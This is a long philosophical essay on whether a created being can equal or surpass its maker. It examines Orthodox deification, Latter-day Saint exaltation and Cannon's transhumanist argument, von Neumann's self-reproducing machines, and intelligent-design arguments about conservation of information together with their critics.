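A creature cannot become uncreated by growing, because being uncreated is not a capacity. An immigrant who becomes a citizen cannot become a native, but she may gain every right that natives have and come to know the country's laws better than any of them. Similarly, the difference in origin would not by itself prevent a creature from equalling God in capacity. Theologians can rule out such equality by adding that God's perfection is infinite and a creature's is not. Neither reason applies to a human maker, who is herself created and finite.

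Athanasius wrote in *Incarnation of the Word* that Christ "was made man that we might be made God". Eastern Christians call this *theosis*, or deification, and regard it as the purpose of human life. In his writings against the Arians, Athanasius held that the Son is God by his own essence, while the people whom the Bible calls gods receive divinity as a gift, by sharing in the Son. He therefore did not mean that people would become what the Father and the Son are. Earlier in *Incarnation of the Word*, also translated as *On the Incarnation*, he wrote that God gave humans a share in the Son's reason, "though in limited degree".

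To explain how people can share in a God whose nature is beyond all understanding, Gregory distinguished that nature, or *essence*, from God's *energies*, through which God is present and active in the world. People cannot know the essence, but they can know the energies from the order of nature and from the growth of virtue in themselves. *Imagine That* compares this knowledge to that of a colour-blind woman who learns that the top traffic light is red. She can then tell when the light is red, although she never sees red as other people do.

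Nearly a thousand years later, the Byzantine theologian Gregory Palamas (c. 1296–1359) used the same distinction to defend monks who said that they experienced God in prayer. He held that the energies are uncreated, so people who share in them share in God and not just in something God has made, while the essence remains out of reach. The distinction explains how people could become God, as Athanasius said, without sharing God's essence, though Athanasius had not put it this way. Greek writers compared deification to metal in a fire, which becomes hot and bright but is still metal.

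Western theologians long objected that the distinction divides God, and scholars still disagree about how real a division Palamas intended. They also dispute how to translate Gregory of Nyssa's Greek word for God's energies. Some choose "operations", which would mean that people come into contact only with what God does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this reading because Gregory insisted that God exists in his energies as much as in his nature.

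The comparison with heated metal shows how a thing can take on another's powers without changing in kind. It does not explain why the thing should always have less of them, since metal can become as hot as the fire around it. For that explanation, the Eastern account depends on Gregory's claim that God's goodness is infinite, so a finite creature always has more to receive. It also depends on God and humans being different in kind, which Latter-day Saints deny.

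## Humans becoming like God: the Latter-day Saint doctrine of exaltation

Members of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints believe that God and human beings are the same kind of being, and that people can grow until they are what God is now. They call this *exaltation*. The doctrine goes back to Joseph Smith (1805–1844), who founded the church in 1830. Smith told his followers to expect to reach God's station, whereas Gregory and Addison thought that a soul could improve forever without equalling God. Church leaders have disagreed since Smith's lifetime about whether God will have moved further ahead by the time people reach it.

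### The texts and their standing

Latter-day Saints accept as scripture *Doctrine and Covenants 93*, a revelation that Smith announced in Ohio in May 1833. It teaches that Christ did not have God's full glory at first but "continued from grace to grace" until he received it, and that people who keep the commandments will receive it too. Verse 28 says that such a person eventually "knoweth all things". According to verse 29, human beings were with God in the beginning, and intelligence "was not created or made, neither indeed can be".

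Two more revelations in the same collection address equality directly. One, from 1832, promises that the saints will "be made equal with him". The other, which Smith recorded in July 1843, says that people who keep a covenant of eternal marriage will be gods "because they have no end" and "because they have all power" (verse 20, as reproduced in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Doctrine and Covenants 132:18–20*).

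Smith gave his fullest account of the doctrine in a sermon that is not part of Latter-day Saint scripture. He delivered it in memory of King Follett, a friend who had died in a well accident, at a conference in Nauvoo, Illinois, on 7 April 1844. In *The King Follett Sermon*, as the Church's magazine *Ensign* reprinted it in 1971, he told his audience that God "was once as we are now, and is an exalted man", and that they had to learn to be gods themselves, "the same as all gods have done before you".

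Four men took notes on the sermon, but none used shorthand, so no complete record exists. *The King Follett Discourse*, an article in the journal BYU Studies, traces the standard text to Jonathan Grimshaw, who combined the notes in 1855. Stan Larson made a new version from the notes in 1978 and it had no substantial differences, which is some reassurance about the wording. Church leaders were nevertheless long uneasy about the sermon. George Albert Smith wrote in 1912 that he had feared the report might be inaccurate or contain something untrue, and the Church's official history omitted it until 1950.

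Lorenzo Snow, who later became the Church's fifth president, summarized the doctrine in a couplet as a missionary in England in 1840: "As man now is, God once was: As God now is, man may be." In *Is President Snow's statement—'As man now is, God once was'*, Lund (1982) wrote that he knew of no official pronouncement in which the Church's presidency had accepted the couplet as doctrine. But the presidency usually issues such pronouncements only when many people misunderstand a teaching, so he didn't think the absence of one settled the matter. His answer appeared in a magazine column meant to give guidance, not to state official policy.

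The Church's modern statement of the doctrine is *Becoming Like God*, an essay on its website that Brigham Young University (BYU) also reproduces. The essay is official but not scripture, and it quotes the sermon extensively. The teaching that people can become gods has scriptural support, while the teaching that God was once human comes from the sermon and the couplet.

### The argument in premises

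The doctrine can be put as an argument:

1. God and human beings are of one kind.
2. Beings of this kind develop from children into adults.
3. Nothing permanently stops a human being from developing.
4. So a human being can become what God is.

The first premise means that no limit keeps humans below God's level. Most Christians treat "child of God" as a metaphor or an honorary title, but Latter-day Saints take it literally, believing that every person is the spirit child of a Heavenly Father and a Heavenly Mother. In *Becoming Like God*, the Church compares people's growth to a child developing the attributes of its parents. If the comparison is only a metaphor, humans might improve for millions of years and still stop far below God.

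If the second premise is true, people's present weakness is not evidence against what they can become, just as a child's weakness is not evidence that it will stay weak. The argument needs the third premise because members of one kind can develop differently. Honeybee queens and workers start as the same kind of egg, but their food as larvae determines which they become, and a grown worker will never turn into a queen. Latter-day Saints believe that people continue to learn and develop after death. They also believe that progress depends on Christ's Atonement and on keeping the commandments, so the conclusion is only that people *can* become what God is.

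The argument depends mostly on its first premise, and the first half of Snow's couplet gives that premise unusually direct support. If God was once human, then at least one human has grown into God, so no limit that applies to all humans can lie below God's level. Adults provide the same kind of evidence about what a child can become. But God's example doesn't show that every human can do the same.

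The Church now says little about the precedent of God's human past. When a reporter asked Gordon B. Hinckley, then its president, about the couplet in 1997, he replied that it "gets into some pretty deep theology that we don't know very much about". According to *The King Follett Discourse*, speakers since the early twentieth century have usually quoted the couplet but discussed mainly its second half. Without that precedent, the argument relies more on literal parentage and on Christ, who grew to a fulness in section 93. But Christ is an awkward precedent, because the same text calls him both the "Firstborn", which suggests younger siblings like him, and the "Only Begotten", which suggests that he is unique.

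The ways in which Latter-day Saints expect to equal God have also changed. Brigham Young, who led most of Smith's followers after his death, said that exalted people would make earths like this one and populate them. According to the BYU Studies article, most Latter-day Saints today expect to take on God's moral attributes, such as benevolence. This is a smaller claim about equality and easier to defend, because a person might equal God in kindness without being able to make a planet.

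### Intelligence that nobody made

Classical theologians distinguished God from everyone else as the only uncreated being. Smith taught that the core of each human being is uncreated too. In his sermon, he asked how people knew that God was self-existent, agreed that he was, and declared that man exists "upon the same principles". He also said that God "never had the power to create the spirit of man at all". The Church's historians note that verse 29 contrasts sharply with the usual Christian belief in God's omnipotence.

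Joseph Smith used his ring to argue that spirits have no beginning. A ring has no beginning, but cutting it gives it both a beginning and an end. He concluded that a spirit with a beginning must also have an end, so an immortal spirit cannot have begun. This does not follow, because something can have a beginning and no end, as the counting numbers do. Believers do not need the argument, though, because Doctrine and Covenants 93:29 states that intelligence "was not created or made."

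The doctrine secures equality partly by denying that God created the core of a person, her intelligence. Strictly speaking, an exalted person is an uncreated intelligence that has become equal to another one, who gave her a body and taught her, rather than a created intelligence that has equalled its creator. Descartes's causal principle therefore does not show that God must be superior to her. Even if the total cause of a person must contain all her perfections, God is only part of that cause.

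Being uncreated does little by itself to make an intelligence equal to God. According to section 93, the elements are eternal too, but that does not make them divine. Intelligences also differ in ability. The Joseph Smith Papers' *Intelligence* summarises the Book of Abraham, another Latter-day Saint scripture, as teaching that God was the most intelligent of them before the world was created. Smith's sermon mentions "weaker intelligences" whom God helps to advance. In the notes he calls the human mind "coequal" with God, but the *Ensign* inserts "co-eternal" in brackets. That reading is probably right, because Smith was arguing about whether minds have a beginning, and a mind already equal to God would not need to advance.

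How much of a person God made depends on what an intelligence is. Church leaders have held two views, according to a summary reproduced on the blog The Millennial Star. In the first, intelligences were individuals before God gave them spirit bodies. In the second, God organised spirits out of eternal intelligent matter, and no individuals existed before that. Young spoke of eternal matter being organised and made able "to receive knowledge and intelligence". The Church has no official position on which view is correct.

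The second view makes exaltation a much better example of a creation equalling its maker. Smith compared God's creation of the world to a man building a ship out of materials he already has. If God made persons in a similar way, then an exalted person is something God made, although not from nothing. But a ship does not grow into a shipbuilder, so this view still needs literal parentage to explain why the person is the same kind of being as God.

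### Does God still learn?

At the conference where Smith preached about Follett, his brother Hyrum said he would not serve a God who lacked any wisdom or power. Hyrum apparently accepted that God might have progressed in the past but not that he was still progressing. Other leaders thought God was still progressing. Wilford Woodruff, later the Church's fourth president, preached in 1857 that God was still increasing in knowledge. Young agreed, and in 1867 he criticised the apostle Orson Pratt's belief that God already knew everything, saying it left God no room to progress. John Widtsoe argued in his *Rational Theology* (1915) that if progress is a law, God must be progressing too.

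The apostle Bruce McConkie sided with Pratt in 1980. In a speech reproduced in FAIR's *Seven deadly heresies*, he called the idea that God is learning new truths "false-utterly, totally, and completely" and blamed it on a twisted reading of Smith's sermon. McConkie said that God progresses only because "his kingdoms increase and his dominions multiply".

To see what each side implies about equality, suppose God and humans follow the same path at the same speed, but God started ten ages earlier. A human's position relative to God then depends only on the shape of the path.

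| Path of knowledge | Human / God at the start | After 5 ages | After 10 ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends at complete knowledge, 100 | 0 / 100 | 50 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Rises by 10 an age forever | 0 / 100 | 50 / 150 | 100 / 200 |
| Doubles every age | 1 / 1,024 | 32 / 32,768 | 1,024 / 1,048,576 |

Pratt and McConkie held that knowledge has a limit, which God has already reached. A human who keeps learning will catch up with God but can't pass him, because there is nothing left to learn. Young and Woodruff held that knowledge has no limit. If God learns at a steady rate, the human stays ten ages behind and the gap remains constant. If learning speeds up, as when knowledge doubles every age, the gap widens.

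Learning might also slow down without ever stopping, in which case the human would keep getting closer to God but never catch up. For example, suppose a being's level is the square root of the number of ages it has been learning, and God started ten ages before the human. God leads by 3.16 when the human starts, but by only 0.49 after the human has been learning for 100 ages.

So McConkie's defence of God's perfection allows humans to equal God in knowledge, whereas the view he called a heresy keeps God permanently ahead. Snow's couplet is compatible with both views, since he wrote that man may be what God "now is". Section 93 favours McConkie's view, because a person who "knoweth all things" has nothing more to learn. A supporter of Young would have to read "all things" as everything there is to know at the time.

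McConkie's God stays ahead of his children in dominion even if they catch up with him in knowledge. In the King Follett sermon, Christ says that when he gets his kingdom he will present it to his Father, who will then "take a higher exaltation" while Christ takes his place. Suppose that an exalted child rules *c* kingdoms and that her Father rules *f* kingdoms besides hers. If her kingdoms also count as his, he rules *f* + *c*. His lead is then *f* however many kingdoms she adds, and it grows if his other children keep adding kingdoms of their own.

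### Gods without a first, and a God with no equal

Young said that there "never was a time when there were not Gods and worlds". If every god was once a human whom an earlier god raised to godhood, the series has no first member. Former members attacked the idea almost immediately, complaining in a newspaper, the *Nauvoo Expositor*, in June 1844 of a doctrine of countless gods as far above our God as he is above us.

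One philosophical objection is that such a series explains how each god became a god but not why there are any gods at all. A character in David Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* argues that once we have explained every member of a collection, nothing remains to explain. Philosophers still dispute whether this reply is enough. But ending the series at a first god is difficult too. If nobody can advance without a god's help, the first god could never have advanced, and if the first god advanced alone, help is not strictly necessary.

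Blake Ostler, a lawyer who wrote the multi-volume *Exploring Mormon Thought*, denies an endless series of gods. He relies on Smith's remark that the Father lived on an earth "the same as Jesus Christ Himself did". Latter-day Saints believe that Jesus was divine before his birth, so on Ostler's reading the Father was also divine before his mortal life, and no god stands above him. Smith's reference to a "head of the Gods" fits this reading. His promise to refute the idea that God was God from all eternity is harder to reconcile with it, although Ostler can reply that a God who set his divinity aside for a mortal life was not God without interruption.

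Ostler's reading avoids the regress but weakens the argument for exaltation. If the Father was divine before he was human, defenders of the doctrine cannot cite his life as a precedent for someone who starts out human becoming God.

Another objection starts from the traditional idea that God exists *necessarily*, meaning he could not have failed to exist. Human beings are contingent, since any of us might never have existed, and no amount of growth can make a contingent being necessary. Latter-day Saints can reply, as Smith taught, that human intelligence is as self-existent as God. This removes a difference in origin, but it does not make anyone necessary, because even something that has always existed might not have existed at all.

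Latter-day Saints could say that every intelligence exists necessarily or that not even God does. The first option multiplies necessary beings. The second makes God and humans alike by giving up God's necessary existence, which classical theologians regard as essential to him. Those theologians would answer that a being whom people can equal is not what they mean by God. Much of the disagreement about exaltation is likewise about what "God" means. Latter-day Saints have a higher view of human beings than other Christians do, but their God is also less remote, because he has a body and did not make the universe from nothing.

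In *Becoming Like God*, the Church also teaches that God's children will always worship him and that their progress "will never change His identity as our Father and our God". *Doctrine and Covenants Theology, Eastern Orthodoxy Terminology* rejects the impression that becoming like God means replacing him or living independently of him. If exalted people need God forever and he does not need them, they are unequal to him in at least that respect.

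Ostler accepts this dependence, holding that people are divine only through a loving union with God and would stop being divine if they left it. While the union lasted, they could still have everything God has, much as a junior partner's vote can count as much as the founder's while she remains in the firm. Section 93 describes Christ this way, as receiving his fulness from the Father yet having "all power". Permanent dependence is therefore compatible with equal capacity, though not with equality in every respect.

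### Cannon's New God Argument

Lincoln Cannon, an American technologist and a member of the Church, has tried to connect human progress with God without starting from scripture. He is a transhumanist, someone who thinks that people should use technology to extend human abilities. He first presented his New God Argument in 2010 and has revised it several times. Cannon (2016), in *New God Argument (Version 3.3)*, defines *superhumanity* as descendants of humanity whose intelligence is greater than that of their evolutionary ancestors in every way. His argument runs as follows, with his labels:

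- F1 (assumption): Humanity will not become extinct before evolving into superhumanity.
- CO1 (assumption): Either humanity will probably become extinct first, or superhumanity would probably not have more "decentralized destructive capacity" than humanity has, or superhumanity would probably be more compassionate than we are.
- CO2 (assumption): Superhumanity would probably have more of that capacity.
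- CO3 (from F1, CO1 and CO2): Superhumanity would probably be more compassionate than we are.
- CR1 (assumption): Either humanity will probably become extinct first, or superhumanity would probably not make many worlds that emulate its own evolutionary past, or our world is probably the work of superhumanity.
- CR2 (assumption): Superhumanity would probably create many such worlds.
- CR3 (from F1, CR1 and CR2): Superhumanity probably created our world.
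- G1 (from CO3 and CR3): Superhumanity would probably be more compassionate than we are, and superhumanity probably created our world.

Cannon adds that a compassionate creator may qualify as God in some religions. CO3 and CR3 both follow by elimination, since each starts from three options and the other assumptions rule out two.

CO1 is based on the idea that a civilisation in which many people can do enormous harm will not last unless they rarely want to. If a million people could each destroy civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, it would have about a 37% chance of surviving that year. But good policing might also keep such people in check, and a policed population need not be compassionate. Cannon's definition of compassion is broad enough to weaken this objection, because it includes a mere capacity to refrain from thwarting others' goals,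 but this also means that his compassionate creator might not be especially kind.

CR1 relies on counting histories. If superhumanity makes 1,000 emulations of its own history, and the people in them are conscious, then only one of the 1,001 histories is the original. Someone with no other way to tell which history she is in should think she is almost certainly in an emulation. The creators in this story were once much like their creations, so Cannon's argument includes a version of the first half of Snow's couplet. The argument also allows for creators who live in someone else's emulation, but the series of creators can end with an original world that nobody emulated.

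In *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God*, Wójtowicz (2025) finds that Cannon's logic works only if "probably" means a chance of more than 50%. In a survey he cites, people took the word to mean anything from 45% to 85%. If 45% counts as probable, a claim and its denial can both be probable, so Cannon cannot use one to rule out the other. Cannon can fix this by stating the 50% threshold.

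A related problem is harder to fix. Cannon defines God as superhumanity that is more compassionate than we are *and* created our world, but in G1 each of these is only probable separately. If each has a 60% chance and they are independent, the chance of both is only 36%. CO3 is also about the superhumanity that humanity would become, while CR3 is about the one that made our world, so Cannon needs a reason to think the second resembles the first. Even if it does, creators could be compassionate to one another and indifferent to the people they emulate. Wójtowicz similarly asks towards whom superhumanity would be compassionate.

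Wójtowicz also argues that F1 and CR3 contradict each other, because in F1 superhumanity comes from humanity and in CR3 humanity comes from superhumanity. The objection fails because we could come from one superhumanity and become another, just as a woman can have both a mother and a daughter.

His last objection is that the argument loses its point because Cannon already assumes in F1 that superhumanity will exist, and later treats superhumanity as God. This goes too far as a criticism of the case for a creator, since F1 is about our descendants and does not specify who made our world. But the objection is correct about whether humans can reach a superhuman level, because F1 assumes that they will. The argument gives someone who puts the chance of F1 at 20% no reason to raise that figure.

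Cannon grants that F1 may be false and suggests that people may have practical or moral reasons to act as if it were true. In *What Is Mormon Transhumanism?*, Cannon (2015) states that the argument does not prove that God exists, and adds that reasons to doubt God may be reasons to doubt humanity's own potential. So a person who hopes for superhuman descendants has some reason to believe in a creator. A person who is sure that nobody created our world has some reason to expect that humanity will die out before it has such descendants, or to reject one of Cannon's other assumptions.

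## Complex beings from simpler causes: natural selection and von Neumann's automaton

Latter-day Saints expect to become gods with the help of someone who is already a god. By contrast, if Darwin was right, natural selection, a process with no intelligence, produced every animal mind, including the human one.

### Ignorance as the artificer

Robert MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin, complained in 1868 that in Darwin's theory "Absolute Ignorance is the artificer". He reduced the theory to the principle that building a perfect machine takes no knowledge of how to build one. He found this absurd, and seems to have thought that stating the principle plainly was enough to refute it.

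The philosopher Daniel Dennett quoted the passage in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He argued that MacKenzie had described the theory correctly and was wrong only to think it absurd. Dennett regarded natural selection as an algorithm, a series of steps so simple that carrying them out takes no understanding. In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), he compared Darwin's idea with Alan Turing's idea that a machine can be a perfect computer without knowing what arithmetic is.

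The comparison supports only part of Dennett's argument. A computer can do sums without understanding them, but Turing understood them, so MacKenzie could reply that the know-how came from the designer. To answer him, Dennett has to explain how a process could build something without know-how, either its own or a designer's.

### How selection builds what no part of it had

Natural selection combines variation, selection and inheritance. Offspring differ slightly from their parents and from one another. Those that cope better with their surroundings leave more offspring, which resemble them, so the next generation starts from the improved version. This process has produced eyes, although nothing in it can see. The errors that create variation occur regardless of what would be useful, death only removes animals, and inheritance only preserves what is already there.

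Inheritance makes complex improvements far more likely. Suppose an improved eye requires ten changes, each of which occurs in one birth in a thousand. All ten will occur together in one birth in 10³⁰. But if each change helps on its own and animals pass it on, each takes about a thousand births to appear, and all ten take about ten thousand, ignoring the time each needs to spread.

The calculation assumes that every change is useful when it appears. The biochemist Michael Behe argues that some living systems could not have evolved this way. He compares them to a mousetrap with five parts, which catches no mice if any part is missing. In *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2005) replies that Behe neglects how a system can evolve for one purpose and later serve another, and how organisms sometimes duplicate a gene, which leaves a spare copy free to change.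 A part can also start out helpful and become indispensable later, when other parts have come to depend on it. So the fact that a system now needs all its parts does not show that it got them all at once.

### Von Neumann's puzzle

The mathematician John von Neumann (1903–1957) discussed whether a machine could make something more complicated than itself in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. Arthur Burks edited the lectures and published them after von Neumann's death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Von Neumann used "complication" to mean a thing's "potentiality to do things", roughly its capacity, rather than how intricate it looks.

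Von Neumann observed that two opposite answers both seem obvious. Living things reproduce, and over many generations their descendants have become far more complicated, so evidently simple things can give rise to complicated ones. But a machine tool is more complicated than the parts people make with it. To build another machine with 500 parts, a machine apparently needs a full description of those parts and the equipment to assemble them. It must then be more complicated than what it builds, so each generation of machines will be simpler than the last.

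Von Neumann tried to settle the matter with imaginary machines because nobody understood living things well enough. His machine floats among an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of loose parts, including rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, switches that process signals, and devices that join or cut other parts. He ignored the problem of fuel.

### A machine that reproduces

The machine consists of a constructor, a copier and a controller, and it carries a description:

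- The constructor, *A*, takes a description of any machine *X* and builds *X* from loose parts, using up the description as it goes.
- The copier, *B*, takes any description and turns it into two copies.
- The controller, *C*, switches *A* and *B* on and off in the right order.
- The description of *X*, written φ(*X*), is a chain of girders in which a side piece stands for 1 and the absence of one stands for 0.

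The constructor can build any machine from its description, much as a player piano can play any roll. Given a long enough description, it can build a machine bigger than itself. Von Neumann admitted that this does not solve the puzzle, because the constructor needs a description of *X* to build *X*, and that description is as complicated as *X*. The copier doesn't solve it either, since two copies of a description are no more complicated than one.

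But the combination can reproduce. Start with *A* + *B* + *C*, carrying a description of *A* + *B* + *C*:

1. *C* makes *B* turn the description into two copies.
2. *C* makes *A* build a new *A* + *B* + *C*, using up one copy.
3. *C* attaches the other copy to the new machine and cuts the pair loose.

The result is a second machine just like the first, with its own description. None of *A*, *B* and *C* can reproduce alone.

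The design works because the machine uses its description in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without following it. If the description also had to describe itself, it would need to contain a description of that description, and so on without end. The copier can duplicate any chain, so the description only has to cover *A*, *B* and *C*. Cells use DNA in much the same way, reading it to make proteins and copying it before they divide. Von Neumann gave his lectures before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953.

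### An offspring with more parts than its parent

So far the offspring only equals its parent. To make the offspring superior, von Neumann added another machine, *D*, to the description. The parent, *A* + *B* + *C*, carries φ(*A* + *B* + *C* + *D*) and builds an *A* + *B* + *C* + *D* that carries the same description.

Suppose *A*, *B* and *C* have 1,000 parts between them, *D* has 50, and the description uses ten girders for each part it describes. The parent then has 1,000 working parts and a chain of 10,500 girders. The offspring has a chain of the same length but 1,050 working parts. If *D* is an adding machine, the offspring can add numbers, which its parent cannot do.

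This refutes the claim that a machine can never build one more complicated than itself, but the improvement is limited. The parent's chain already held the plan for *D*, so something must have put it there. The growth also stops after one generation, because the offspring's offspring will have 1,050 parts too. For machines to keep getting more complicated, the description has to change.

Von Neumann considered random changes to single elements, which he called mutations. A mutation in the parent's *A*, *B* or *C* usually prevents the parent from reproducing properly. A mutation in the description of *A*, *B* or *C* makes the offspring sterile. But a mutation in the description of *D* gives the offspring an altered *D*, which it passes on. Such machines have inheritance and variation, so natural selection could act on them.

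A growing crystal also makes more of itself, but nobody would say that it reproduces as an animal does. According to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann knew that there were simpler ways for something to copy itself than his design, but he wanted to know what a thing needs in order to evolve. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, adds that he wanted the machines to do useful work besides reproducing, and that this work could become more complex as they evolved.

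### The threshold

Von Neumann reconciled the two obvious answers by proposing a threshold. A machine with fewer than some minimum number of parts can make only machines simpler than itself, while one with more parts can make machines as complicated as itself or more so. Above the threshold, the process can become "explosive" if properly arranged, with each generation more complicated than the last. A lathe is presumably far below the threshold and an animal above it. Von Neumann thought the minimum was in the millions of parts, but admitted he had no good estimate.

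*The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* makes the idea more precise by ranking each system by its ability to generate others. It proves that the rank falls from parent to offspring in most cases, but need not fall above a certain threshold. The rank does not measure intelligence, so it does not show how clever a maker must be to make something cleverer.

The minimum for self-copying alone may be much lower than von Neumann's millions. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, notes that von Neumann left open how simple a self-reproducing system could be, and that Christopher Langton later showed such a system need not be able to build other things. But a system that can only build copies of itself has no obvious way to build something better.

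Von Neumann also did not prove that his machines would improve. In an unfinished manuscript, he asked whether machines that build machines could progress from simpler to more complicated types, and from less efficient to more efficient ones. He thought he could answer yes to his other questions, including whether a machine can reproduce, but he said a similar answer to this one would mean little until someone had defined the question better, especially "efficiency". His construction shows that a machine can have more complicated offspring, but the claim that a line of machines will keep improving needs separate evidence.

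### Conservation of information

Von Neumann's machine needs a plan for *D*, and some modern critics of Darwin argue that the plan must ultimately come from a mind. The most technical of them is William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher who supports intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of an intelligent designer. He and the engineer Robert Marks have in effect revived the causal principle, replacing perfection with information.

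Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, compare searches for a small target in a large space. Let *p* be the chance that a blind search succeeds and *q* the chance that an assisted one does. They define the *active information* in the assisted search as

*I*₊ = log₂(*q*/*p*)

Each bit of active information doubles the chance of success. One of their examples is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9, which gives 100,000 combinations. A person who tries eight of them has an 8 in 100,000 chance of opening the lock. If they know that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain and their chance rises to 8 in 3,125. The chance is 32 times better, so the active information is 5 bits.

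They also use the phrase METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which the biologist Richard Dawkins used in *The Blind Watchmaker* to show the power of accumulating small improvements. The phrase has 28 characters, counting spaces, and each could be any of 27 symbols, so there are 27²⁸ possible strings, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰. The difficulty of finding the right one blindly is 28 × log₂ 27, or about 133 bits.

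Dembski and Marks analyse a search in which every correct character locks into place and the computer draws the others again. (Their sample draws are not as random as they look. One of them, read backwards, is "Listen are these designed too".) The chance of completing the phrase within *Q* draws is

*q* = (1 − (26/27)^*Q*)²⁸

while a blind search that draws a whole new string each time has a chance of about *Q*/27²⁸.

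| Draws | Blind search, *p* | Locking search, *q* | Active information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 83 bits |
| 50 | 4.2 × 10⁻³⁹ | 0.01 | 121 bits |
| 100 | 8.4 × 10⁻³⁹ | 0.52 | 126 bits |
| 200 | 1.7 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.99 | 125 bits |

The last figure is slightly lower because the locking search's chance of success is already near its maximum, while extra draws still double the blind search's chance.

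Dembski and Marks attribute the active information to the programmer, who knew the phrase and had the computer check each character against it. They are right about this program. It can only produce a phrase its maker already had, so it is poor evidence that a creation can surpass its maker. They then conclude that no search can beat blind search without active information, so it is inappropriate to describe evolutionary algorithms as creating new information.

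This does not establish that the active information comes from a mind. Suppose nobody tells the person at the lock anything, but the wheels are badly made and can stop only at even digits. Her chance improves by the same factor of 32, so the formula again gives 5 bits. An early criticism, in *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"* (The Panda's Thumb, 2007), was that Dembski and Marks take logarithms of probabilities and rename them "information". The number measures only how much easier the search became, although the name suggests that someone was informed.

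### Averaging over all landscapes

Dembski had another reason for thinking that natural selection needs help from a mind. Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape in which each possible DNA sequence is a place, and its height is how well an organism with that sequence would survive and reproduce. Natural selection tends to move populations uphill. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved a "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that, averaged over all possible landscapes, every search method that never revisits a place does equally well, so climbing uphill is no better than searching blindly. In his book *No Free Lunch* (2002), Dembski argued that natural selection can therefore succeed only if the landscape or the search method already contains information about the target, and that such information comes from intelligence.

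A small example shows why the theorem is true. Suppose there are three DNA sequences, each either fit or unfit, which makes eight possible landscapes. A searcher finds that the first sequence is fit. Four landscapes remain, and the second and third sequences are each fit in two of them, so she has no reason to test one before the other. In the published version of his paper, *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (2006), Häggström compares the theorem to looking for the ace of spades in a shuffled, face-down deck, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other.

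Averaging over all landscapes thus amounts to assuming that the fitness of one sequence has no connection with the fitness of any other. Häggström objects that real organisms don't work this way. If they did, changing one letter in a healthy person's DNA would be as bad as assembling a new genome at random, which would almost certainly not produce a living creature. Children are born with new mutations all the time, so none of us would be here. Similar sequences in fact tend to have similar fitness, and a small change that improves fitness often leads towards sequences that are fitter still. He sees no need for a designer to explain this, because throughout nature "like causes tend to have like consequences".

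Dembski's critics disagree about how well natural selection would work if the fitness landscape were random. PvM (2006), in *Intelligent Design Explained*, quotes Erik Tellgren's view that evolution would not do prohibitively badly, whereas Häggström finds it hard to see how it could work at all. The objection to Dembski holds in either case because the actual landscape is not random.

### The search for a search

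Dembski (2006), in *The Conservation of Information*, also reasons that a good search must itself be found, and he asks whether this "search for a search" is any easier than the original one. Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, measure the difficulty of this higher-level search. Their main result is that if blind search has a chance *p* of success, at most a fraction *p*/*q* of all possible searches have a chance of *q* or better. For example, if blind search has a chance of one in a million, at most one search in 500,000 has a chance of at least a half, so a search picked at random is very unlikely to be a good one.

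The biologist Joe Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English answer this in *Fitness surfaces and searches* (2015). The "possible searches" include ones that move toward lower fitness and ones that ignore fitness altogether. A process in which fitter organisms leave more offspring is already very unusual among these searches, but it occurs wherever organisms reproduce and differ in fitness, without anyone having to choose it.

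To illustrate, they imagine an organism with a DNA sequence of 1,000 bases. It compares its sequence with the 3,000 that differ from it by one base, and moves to the fittest. After one step, its chance of having the best possible sequence is about 3,001 times that of a random guess, no matter how sharply fitness varies between similar sequences.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the organism has examined 3,001 sequences, and a blind search of that many would have the same chance. English also simulated the climb on a purely random landscape, where it typically ended higher than 99.98% of all sequences. Drawing about 5,000 sequences at random and keeping the best would do roughly as well. On a random landscape, then, climbing has no advantage over an equally long blind search, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies.

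Evolution's advantage over blind search depends on how smooth the fitness landscape is. In the smoothest case, each base contributes separately to fitness. A random sequence of 1,000 bases then has about 750 wrong, and the organism corrects one at each step. It reaches the best sequence after about 2.25 million comparisons, while a blind search would need something like 10⁶⁰². Real landscapes are not that smooth, but Felsenstein and English argue that ordinary physics makes them much smoother than random ones, because things that are far apart usually interact only weakly. For instance, two harmful changes are usually worse than one, whereas on a random landscape we couldn't predict the effect of both from the effect of each.

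The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. The Panda's Thumb's *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (2015) quotes a reply from a defender of the argument, who grants that a landscape somewhat smoother than expected by chance would provide some active information. The defender doubts that this is enough to account for biology but admits having no proof. This is a large concession, because the argument's appeal was that mathematics alone could show that selection is not enough.

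Dembski still defends the conservation of information. In January 2026, the ID the Future podcast *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* described it as the principle that information in a search is "redistributed from pre-existing sources". A biologist can accept this if the sources include the laws of physics and animals' environments. Felsenstein and English leave it to cosmologists to decide whether someone designed those laws. But if the environment can supply the information, the principle limits a maker no more than Descartes's did, because the maker is again only one of several contributors.

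### How fast, and for which makers

Natural selection has no intelligence, yet it produced human beings, so it is a counterexample to the claim that nothing can be more intelligent than its maker. Someone who believes that God designed the laws of physics can still say that the ultimate cause of human intelligence is more intelligent than we are, but the claim fails for nearer causes. Our ancestors about 400 million years ago were fish, and although each generation was much like its parents, some of their descendants can now do calculus.

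People have not surpassed natural selection at everything, since it has produced mice, which no engineer can yet build. But people can think about a problem before acting, which natural selection cannot do.

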